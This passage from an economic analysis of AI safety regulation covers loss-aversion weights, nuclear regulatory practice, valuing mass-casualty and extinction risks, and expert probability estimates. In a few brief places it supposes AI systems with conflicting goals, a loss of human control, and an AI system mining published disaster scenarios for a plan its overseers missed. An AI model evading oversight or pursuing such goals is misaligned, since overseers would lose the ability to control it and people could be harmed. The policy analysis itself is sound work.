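Neither the statute nor the courts give a number for this, but regulators have used several. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general safety regulator, mentions factors from the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant: up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by an independent taskforce, describes a similar practice for new nuclear installations. The factor is 10 at the upper risk level, which a new plant should at least meet, and 1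 at the lower level, where inspectors stop pressing for improvements. At the upper level, a precaution that prevents $1 million of expected harm is therefore compulsory unless it costs more than $10 million.

Under this approach, a regulator who looked only at individual risk would give a rare AI catastrophe no extra weight. In the break-even example, a 2.5% yearly chance of 10,000 deaths averages 250 deaths a year, or a yearly risk of about 0.7 in a million for each of 340 million Americans. British guidance treats a risk of one in a million a year as broadly acceptable for a member of the public, so the factor would be about 1. The guidance also covers society's concerns, though, and a disaster that killed 10,000 people at once would certainly raise them.

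The taskforce wants to abolish the gross disproportion test. It found the case law inconsistent and noted that other countries don't use the test. In a 2011 case, which the law firm Burges Salmon identifies as Quantum v Baker, a Supreme Court judge called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding. The taskforce recommended a proportionality test that would weigh the likelihood and scale of the harm, the cost of a precaution, and the chance that the precaution prevents a desirable activity.

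The taskforce also found that companies rarely calculate the costs, and that a large majority of their assessments rely on qualitative arguments. The factor of 10 therefore more often reflects a general attitude than a calculation, and it can lead to very poor value for money. One reactor designer made an expensive change to its ventilation filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The taskforce blamed such decisions partly on a culture of risk aversion among companies and regulators.

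In March 2026 the UK government promised legislation to clarify the meaning of proportionality, after a summer consultation to ensure that the change would not reduce protection for workers and the public. It also set up a panel to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, but ruled out changing the general risk framework for other industries. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress and that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. The nuclear regulator expected to publish its revised safety principles in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The government's deadline for the whole programme is the end of 2027, so the gross disproportion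 test may remain for another year.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts from a λ of 1. It puts a dollar value on each person-rem of radiation that a measure avoids, where one person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. The NRC raised this value from $2,000 to $5,200 in 2022. The new figure is a VSL of $9 million multiplied by a cancer risk of about 5.8 in 10,000 per rem, with no extra weight for safety. A change that costs $1 million and avoids 100 person-rem brings a benefit of $520,000 and fails. With the British factor of 10, it would pass easily. (The calculation assumes that even tiny doses carry a proportional risk, an assumption that the Trump administration has signalled it wants to abandon.)

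Under its backfitting rule, the NRC can order a change to an existing nuclear plant whatever it costs if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public. Any other change must substantially increase safety, and the increase must justify the cost. In effect, the weight λ is unlimited for changes needed for adequate protection and 1 for the rest. The requirement of a substantial increase also excludes some small improvements that would pass an ordinary benefit-cost test.

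An AI law could use the same structure, requiring safety testing for a few extreme dangers and applying a benefit-cost test to everything else. Most of the argument would be about which dangers count as extreme.

The European Union came close to an unlimited λ in its AI Act. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, analysed the draft rules for high-risk systems, such as those that affect people's access to jobs or education. The Commission wanted developers to reduce risks "as far as possible" until the remaining risk was "acceptable," with no mention of cost. The European Parliament proposed a reasonableness standard that would let developers weigh costs against benefits. The final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps "acceptable" and requires developers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible," again with no mention of cost.

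Europe had already tried a rule like this for medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost, and afterwards manufacturers had to reduce risks without regard to economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. Every developer has to stop reducing risk at some point, so a law that forbids weighing costs is likely to make developers hide the calculation. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a reasonableness standard would earn more trust, because developers would have to defend their choices openly.

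### Who suffers the loss?

A mandate also imposes losses. If a regulator withdraws a medical model that a hospital relies on, its patients lose something they had. Under loss aversion, that loss should also count double.

The answer therefore depends on what people regard as normal. In the earlier example of ten releases a year, tests and paperwork made up $36 million of the mandate's $526 million cost, and delayed or abandoned models made up the rest. If only the disaster counts as a loss, a λ of 2 cuts the break-even probability from 2.6% to 1.3%. If the money that developers spend also counts as a loss, the break-even probability is 1.4%. If users regard the missing models as a loss too, λ applies to costs and benefits alike, so it cancels out and the probability stays at 2.6%.

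It can even make a mandate harder to justify. If people treat their current rules as normal, the $500 million cost of introducing the mandate counts as a loss and the damage it prevents counts as a gain. With a λ of 2, the mandate must then prevent $1 billion of damage a year, which raises the break-even probability to 5%. Once the mandate exists, giving up its protection counts as the loss, so it is worth keeping as long as the probability is above 1.25%. At a probability of 3%, a government would therefore decline to introduce the mandate but would keep one it already had.

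Robinson and Hammitt think it illogical for a decision to depend on the starting point in this way, at least when the same people pay for a rule and benefit from it. They also warn about rules that reduce the risk of death for some people and increase it for others. Suppose a testing mandate prevents ten deaths a year from misuse but delays medical models that would have prevented fifteen. If only the deaths from misuse count double, the ten count as twenty, so the mandate passes even though five more people die each year than without it.

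One reply is that a disaster and a missing product are different. People who never had a new medicine don't feel its absence the way they would feel a pandemic, and Knetsch and colleagues would measure a forgone gain by willingness to pay. They admit, however, that what people regard as normal is largely an empirical question. Nobody seems to have studied this for delayed AI models, and a patient who has read about a promising model might already think of it as hers.

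The distinction does affect when to test. Holding back a new model denies people a gain, but withdrawing a released model takes away something they use. Loss aversion therefore favours testing before release over withdrawal afterwards. In the earlier example of a strong test, a λ of 2 raised the share of safe models blocked from 23% to 31%. For a model that people already use, it would double the weight on false alarms as well as on misses, so the share would stay at 23%. Developers could exploit this by releasing models early, because withdrawing a product is harder once millions of people depend on it.

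### How much difference λ makes

Even if these objections fail, a plausible λ changes the result less than most of the other inputs. The table shows the break-even probability for the $500 million mandate when each weight multiplies all of the disaster's damage and none of the costs.

| Source of the weight | λ | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| No extra weight | 1 | 2.5% |
| Falling value of money, loss spread evenly | 1.003 | 2.49% |
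| Reanalysis of gambling experiments | 1.3 | 1.9% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | 1.1% |
| Geometric mean gap between the two prices | 3.3 | 0.76% |
| British nuclear practice at the upper risk level | 10 | 0.25% |

Counting losses twice as much as gains (λ = 2) would change the conclusion only for people who put the probability of disaster between 1.25% and 2.5%. Leaving delays and abandoned models out of the cost made a much bigger difference, lowering the break-even probability almost fifteenfold.

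Someone who thinks the true probability is 0.01% a year would need a λ of 250 to justify the mandate. At that weight, the government would pay up to $2.5 billion to prevent one expected death, and spending the entire yearly output of the United States at that rate would prevent only about 12,400 deaths. A dollar is worth more to people who have less, but that would justify a λ of 250 only if the disaster destroyed 99.6% of consumption. A disaster of that size would do far more than $100 billion of damage, so the analyst should raise D before arguing about λ.

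## Putting a value on a rare catastrophe

The $100 billion disaster in the break-even example kills 10,000 people. An engineered pandemic could kill millions, and some AI researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone. The simplest way to extend D to such events is to keep multiplying deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL). The table does this for the United States at $10 million per death and gives the break-even probability for the $500 million mandate that removes a fifth of the risk.

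| US deaths | D | D compared with yearly US output | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 billion | 0.3% | 1 in 40 |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 32% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10 million | $100 trillion | 3 times | 1 in 40,000 |
| 340 million (everyone) | $3,400 trillion | 110 times | 1 in 1.4 million |

Almost anyone who takes the danger of extinction seriously would put its yearly probability above 1 in 1.4 million, so the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of D.

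D also includes losses other than deaths. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid would cost the United States $16 trillion, assuming 625,000 deaths. Even at $10 million each, those deaths account for only about $6 trillion of that.

### Can the VSL stretch that far?

The last row looks absurd because no country could pay 110 times its yearly output for anything. Economists estimate the VSL from small risks, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the job, and people who face a much larger risk run out of money to pay for removing it.

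Suppose a woman has W = $2.24 million to spend over the rest of her life, which is 40 years at the average American consumption of $56,000. With a relative risk aversion of 2, and ignoring interest, the most she would pay to remove a risk r of dying now is

VSL × r / (1 + VSL × r / W)

| Risk removed | Risk × VSL | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $96,000 |
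| 10% | $1 million | $691,000 |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.5 million |

The simple multiplication is nearly exact for risks up to about 1% but badly wrong at 50%. Hammitt reaches a similar result with a more general model in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*. The VSL works well until the payment takes up a substantial part of a person's income.

So the VSL fails when a rule greatly changes each person's risk, regardless of how many people the disaster would kill. If a mandate removes a fifth of a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction, each American's yearly risk of death falls by 2 in 10,000, which is close to the job risks used to estimate the VSL. The benefit is $2,000 per person per year, or $680 billion in total, which Americans could pay.

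The method was harder to apply to Covid. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* modelled changes in the risk of death of nearly 1% in one year, far larger than those in ordinary regulation, and adjusted the VSL for this. Hammitt also points out that Covid mostly killed the elderly, while the usual VSL is for an average resident, and that people who have just lost income will pay less for safety. An AI catastrophe that killed people of all ages would at least avoid the age problem.

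### Jones's case for spending 1% of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the VSL to human extinction. He starts with a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). But the payment protects all the years a person has left, and people could spread it out. Over two decades it comes to $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5% of gross domestic product (GDP). Over one decade it would be more than 10%.

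That is the value of removing the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes, and Jones built a model to include this. A typical American gives up a share of consumption for a period of ten years, at the end of which the extinction risk either happens or doesn't. The risk falls with total spending x according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share that spending could ever remove, and α measures how well the money works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is a half. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, so the risk would fall from 1% to 0.75%. Relative risk aversion is 2, and future generations count for nothing.

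In Jones's baseline, the best spending share is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Some of his variations show how much this share depends on the inputs.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
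| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

He then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, such as an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was small and the spending did little to reduce it.

These shares are hard to reconcile with the model's own inputs. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at a VSL of $10 million. Spending the recommended 15.8% for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a point, worth about $33,000. The problem appears to be that Jones weighs the loss of a share of one year's consumption against the safety that ten years of spending would buy.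 If we count all ten years of spending as a cost, the best level of spending is zero in the baseline and, by a rough calculation, in most of the simulations. Jones kept the 1% conclusion in the published chapter.

The simpler part of the argument still holds. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. At an extinction cost of $3,400 trillion, spending that much breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 34,000. In the baseline, the first $100 billion lowers it by only about 1 in 90,000, but nobody has measured α, and the first projects a government funds could be much better than average. A $500 million mandate would have to lower the probability by about 1 in 7 million to break even.

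Jones also compares AI with Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Since many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, he suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile. In the survey he cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% is also roughly the share of people who died despite the precautions, whereas the benefit of the precautions was the deaths they prevented. Covid shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a visible danger, but it is weaker evidence of how much they should spend to avoid one they can't see.

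### How much risk is fast growth worth?

A mandate can also delay any benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept for those benefits. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and that each year of using it brings a 1% chance of killing everyone.

He values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times an American's yearly consumption. A 1% risk in the first year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. Once it is worth ten times their yearly consumption, the expected loss equals the gain, and they should stop using AI.

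How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption.

- With logarithmic utility, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of satisfaction. Consumption would have to rise 55-fold before a year of life was worth ten times as much. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 33%.
- With a relative risk aversion of 2, satisfaction has a ceiling. People stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and they have run a 4% risk.
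- With a relative risk aversion of 3, they stop after 2.4 years and a 2% risk.

If AI brought a 2% yearly risk instead of 1%, the first year would bring a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so all of them should refuse to start. In his 2025 slides, Jones puts the acceptable risk at 2% or less for a risk aversion of 2 or 3, but his tables support that figure only for a risk aversion of 3 and give 4% to 5% for a risk aversion of 2.

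Even enormous wealth changes little because satisfaction has a ceiling. In a second version of the model, AI brings a one-time risk of extinction and then infinite consumption. People with a risk aversion of 2 should accept a risk of at most 7%, and those with a risk aversion of 3 should accept at most 2.6%. With logarithmic utility, people should accept any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this result unappealing, and it is a good reason not to use logarithmic utility for extinction.

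Cures for disease change the result because they add years of life, which don't lose their value the way a third television does. Suppose people discount the future by 1% a year and also face a 1% yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes. A lifetime of constant satisfaction is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 good years today. If AI halved the risk of dying, it would be worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. The gamble pays as long as

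(1 − δ) × 67 > 50

which means an extinction risk δ of up to 25%. Adding the faster growth raises the limit to 29% for a risk aversion of 2 and to 26.5% for 3.

Probably the strongest argument against slowing AI down is that delay could itself cause deaths, and this applies to testing as well. If AI would halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each month of delay would mean about 140,000 more American deaths. A one-month test would then save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 2,400. Counting years of life instead of lives would favor the test more, because extinction would also kill the young. However, a single model is unlikely to have so large an effect on medicine, and a regulator could approve medical tools faster than general-purpose models.

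The model is also too limited in offering only two choices, using AI at once or giving it up. Jones notes that waiting until AI is safer may be better than either. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, another writer's extension of his model, allows for economic growth without advanced AI and for a pause to do safety work. Both weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because rejecting that risk no longer means giving up the gains.

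### An ordinary benefit-cost case

Many arguments for preventing extinction rest on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do far more to prevent catastrophes even if those people don't count.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next 100 years: 10% for an AI disaster, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for the next decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five out of nine people, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years.

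They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and they think it would lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1 points, or 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest VSL that the Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
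4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% cuts it to $646 billion.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to people who are already alive. With a VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The result depends on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by imagining a large set of worlds consistent with what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This clarifies the claim but adds no evidence for it. The package is also a poor guide to AI rules, because about $300 billion of its estimated cost is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On Shulman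 and Thornley's cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000.

Ord challenged the calculation in the online discussion of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. Britain has a fifth of the US population and, by his rough figure, uses a VSL about a fifth as large. The same package would therefore bring Britain a twenty-fifth of the benefit, or about $26 billion, for $400 billion of spending. Even the more generous American estimate, about $8 trillion, would fall to $322 billion. Thornley and Shulman answer that countries could share the cost. Ord accepts this in principle but notes that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

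His other objection is more relevant to AI rules. A package that barely passes on average probably contains parts that fail. The reply is that the estimates were deliberately cautious, so each part might pass under more reasonable assumptions. That is plausible, but an analyst would have to show it for each measure, and the AI measures have the least evidence.

Ord also remarks that officials usually object to basing large spending decisions on speculative numbers. The reply is that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. Strictly, "unbiased" means right on average, and nobody can check whether guesses about unprecedented events meet that standard.

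According to the American Economic Association's summary of a 2015 article by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, a government should consider all the large risks it faces together, because each one affects how much the others matter. Suppose a country faces five possible disasters, and preventing each would cost 15% of its consumption. After preventing three, it would have 61% of its consumption left. With a relative risk aversion of 2, each remaining dollar would be worth 2.7 times as much as before, so the fourth project might not be worthwhile even if it passed a benefit-cost test on its own. This effect matters for spending on the scale of Jones's 15.8%, but a testing mandate would cost far too little for it to matter.

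### People who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent all future births. An analyst can include them by adding their value to D, but the result depends heavily on the discount rate. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. If each lost birth counted as much as a death, the loss would be $36 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 2%, all future births together would be worth about $1,800 trillion today, which would raise the $3,400 trillion for the living by about half. At 7% they would add only 15%, and without discounting the sum would have no limit.

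Because money earns interest, a dollar in the future is worth less than a dollar today, but it is hard to say why a person born in 2226 should count for less than one born tomorrow. Many philosophers think that when people are born has no bearing on how much they count, but they disagree about whether it is a loss when someone is never born.

Giving future people more weight doesn't always favour caution. When Jones lowered his discount rate, he found that people with a risk aversion of 2 should accept only a 3% risk in return for infinite consumption, down from 7%. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose to 91%, because every later generation would live longer and, in this version of the model, the population would grow faster. A simpler example, with a fixed number of births and doubled lifespans, gives an acceptable risk of 50%.

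Shulman and Thornley would not have governments treat the failure to create future people as an overwhelming loss. Doing so would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive now for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept that. They would instead count what living people are willing to pay for the sake of future ones. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, which would save few people in a disaster but could let the survivors rebuild.

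Ord disagrees with part of this. He sees nothing undemocratic in leaders sometimes acting on moral grounds before the public is ready, as they did in ending slavery. He also says that someone can value future people equally and still limit the sacrifices a government may demand. Thornley and Shulman respond that an official can't use such views to determine how much risk reduction a billion dollars has to buy. The disagreement doesn't affect whether to adopt an AI mandate that already passes a benefit-cost test that counts only living people. It matters for rules that are very expensive, or that reduce the chance of extinction without doing much about smaller disasters.

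### Is one disaster worse than many accidents?

In a standard benefit-cost analysis, 1,000 deaths in one disaster count the same as 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. This makes sense from each person's point of view, since a 1 in a million chance of dying is the same risk whether or not others would die too. By the same reasoning, a certainty that 10% of people die is as bad in Jones's model as a 10% chance that everyone does, although he acknowledges that many people don't see it that way.

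Some safety regulators treat large accidents differently. British guidance regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts often extend this to other sizes by requiring an accident with ten times the deaths to be ten times rarer, which gives every death the same weight. The Netherlands has long used a stricter guide value for sites with dangerous chemicals. Accidents that kill ten or more people should happen at most once in 100,000 years, and those that kill 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. An accident with ten times the deaths must therefore be 100 times rarer, which in effect gives each death in the larger accident ten times the weight.

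These limits are for individual sites, and the Dutch rule gives absurd results when applied to a national disaster. It treats harm as growing with the square of the number of deaths, so one disaster that kills 10,000 people is as bad as 100 million accidents that kill one person each. If the exponent were 1.2 instead of 2, the same disaster would count as about 63,000 deaths. The break-even probability for the $500 million mandate would then be 0.4%, compared with 2.5% when every death counts equally.

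There is little evidence that the public wants deaths in large accidents to count for more than deaths in small ones. In 1995, in research for the London Underground, the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked people how they valued preventing each kind of death and found no clear premium for large accidents. People valued preventing a death on the Underground about 50% more than preventing one on the road, but apparently because passengers have less control over their safety.

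Large disasters can still do more harm per death than small ones, because they can overwhelm hospitals, bankrupt insurers and frighten people away from useful technology. But the death toll is a poor measure of this harm. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, yet it contributed to years of expensive regulation and public opposition. An analyst should estimate such losses and add them to D instead of multiplying the deaths by an arbitrary factor.

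A special weight seems most natural for extinction, because nobody would be left to recover. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 experiment by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, who asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Only 23% thought that the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from nobody to 80%. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. A regulator who based the weight for extinction on such a survey could therefore get very different answers depending on how the questions were worded.

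## When nobody knows the probability

A break-even probability is useful only if officials can judge whether the real probability is above or below it. For floods and plane crashes, they can check historical records. AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of the earlier examples, so officials have to estimate the probability some other way or decide without an estimate.

### Asking experts

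The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Expected damage is proportional to this probability, so a regulator who trusts every researcher equally should use the mean, which is about three times the median.

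The question had no deadline, so the annual risk depends on the period assumed. A 5% chance is about 1 in 2,000 a year if spread over a century and about 1 in 400 a year if spread over 20 years. The answer also depends on who is asked. The mean answer to nearly the same question was 50.5% among the audience at a public event at Harvard. Neither that audience nor the AI researchers who answer surveys about AI are a random sample.

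The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's answers to more precise questions, asked in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, said 70%, and the general public said 35%. The median expert also gave a 2% chance that by 2100 AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

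Other estimates are much higher. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports one of the results, a one in five chance that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI if developers go at full speed through an 18-month period of very rapid progress.

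At the other end, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) argues that today's systems improve parts of themselves under human direction, which is far from self-sustaining improvement. He gives no probability, and his argument does not cover a person who uses AI to make a pathogen.

The table converts the estimates to yearly probabilities, assuming that the danger is the same every year.

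| Source | Event | Estimate | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% |
| Same experts, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2% by 2100 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Same experts, rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 10% by 2100 | 1 in 700 |
| MIT panel, as Axios reports it | Dangerous weapons capabilities, or harm that could kill millions | 20% within 5 years | 4.4% |
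| AI researchers, 2023 median | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5%, no date | 1 in 2,000 over a century |
| AI Futures Project | Loss of control | 75% within 18 months | 60% |

The highest figure is more than 2,000 times the lowest, partly because the events differ, so the same p* doesn't apply to all of them. The $500 million mandate breaks even at 2.5% a year if the disaster does $100 billion of damage. If the typical event did that much, the experts' forecast of 3.9% a year would justify the mandate, while the public's, about 1.7%, would not. But an event that kills 50 people does only about $500 million of damage. If one happened every year and the mandate prevented a fifth of them, it would save $100 million a year, which is less than it costs.

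For the largest catastrophes, the disagreement about p matters much less. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of Americans would do $340 trillion of damage at $10 million per death, so the mandate would break even if the annual probability were about 1 in 136,000. The lowest estimate in the table is 37 times higher. At that estimate, the mandate would break even by removing only about 0.5% of the risk, so the main question is whether testing can do that.

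These forecasts probably understate p, the probability without the rule. The median expert in the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panelists also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could happen. An agency that used their numbers as p would be counting protection that the rule is supposed to provide as part of the baseline.

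### Building an estimate from scenarios

Another approach is to split a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) says he thinks experts can do this for human extinction. He suggests multiplying the probabilities that researchers build an AI with superhuman general abilities, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then wipes us out. Each step has partial precedents, such as AI systems that already misbehave and species that humans have driven to extinction.

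The probability of each step is easier to discuss than the total, but errors in the steps multiply. Suppose three steps have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, which multiply to 1%. If each probability could be between half and twice its estimate, the total could be anywhere from 0.125% to 8%.

More elaborate models have a similar weakness. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and making its AI more capable. He takes the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed as an input from the AI Futures Project, so the model can't confirm it. The model can, however, estimate e. In one policy, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research for a while and then develops its AI along the usual path. That leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five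 years of service. The result holds only if safety research is at least moderately productive, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of it removes.

Both approaches cover only disasters that someone has already thought of. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI poses a harder problem because nobody can list all the possible outcomes, and it proposes a procedure for extending the list.

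1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that has never happened.
2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do.
3. The agency adds the result to its estimate of total risk, together with any real disasters, and publishes it.
4. It then writes another story and repeats the process.

In one of their stories, a terrorist asks an AI model for a toxic compound that is cheap to make, produces it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 riders. Suppose the underwriters expected 1,000 deaths, or $10 billion of damage, and put the chance at 1 in 200 a year. The story would add $50 million a year to the expected loss. A mandate that removed a fifth of the risk would reduce that loss by $10 million a year, so fifty separate stories of that size would be needed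 to cover a cost of $500 million.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who ignores imagined disasters underestimates the total, but their proof assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Their precedent offers limited support for that assumption. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. That exercise estimates D, and the insurers did not have to say how likely the bomb was. (The terrorism model that LaTourrette and Willis used did include probabilities.)

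Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters is the best part of the proposal. A vivid story can make an event seem likely, and underwriters who did not write it can more easily conclude that it will almost never happen. But if they are as frightened as the writers, the procedure can be worse than casual guesswork. Adding stories also always raises the total, so the agency has to avoid counting ten versions of the subway attack as ten different risks. Publishing the stories is risky too, because terrorists can read them, and so could an AI system looking for a plan that its overseers had missed.

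### Can officials always name a number?

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) distinguishes pure uncertainty from bounded uncertainty, in which officials know only that a probability is between, for example, 1% and 5%. Break-even analysis can settle some cases of bounded uncertainty, such as the earlier example of a risk between 0.1% and 1%, but no cases of pure uncertainty.

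One old suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the result does depend on how the possibilities are listed. The chance of disaster is a half if the list is "disaster" and "no disaster", but two thirds if it is "pandemic", "cyberattack" and "neither".

Many economists deny that the problem exists. Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability, since their choices imply one. A government that rejects the $500 million mandate, for example, acts as though p is below 2.5%. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, which doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. Both points seem right. Officials can use break-even analysis to find the probability their decision implies, but not to judge whether they should believe it. Still, Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty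 is rare in regulation, and that officials can usually give at least a range.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

The best-known rule for deciding without probabilities is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose new AI models are worth $50 billion a year to their users and a disaster would cause $100 billion in damage.

| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
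|---|---|---|
| No rule | +$50 billion | −$50 billion |
| $500 million mandate that removes a fifth of the risk | +$49.5 billion | −$50.5 billion |
| $500 million mandate that removes all of the risk | +$49.5 billion | +$49.5 billion |
| Ban on new models | 0 | 0 |

Maximin favours the perfect mandate. If no test is perfect, it favours the ban, even if the chance of disaster is one in a billion. If a ban is politically impossible, it favours no rule over the realistic mandate. Maximin compares only worst cases, and the realistic mandate's worst case is the same disaster plus the mandate's $500 million cost, so making the disaster less likely doesn't improve its ranking.

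Following the philosopher John Rawls, Sunstein defends maximin only when nobody can assign probabilities, people care little about what they could gain above the safe option, and the alternatives have outcomes they could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. If removing the danger costs almost nothing, the rule is obviously right but hardly needed. In most real choices removing the danger costs more, and Sunstein raises three objections to using maximin for them.

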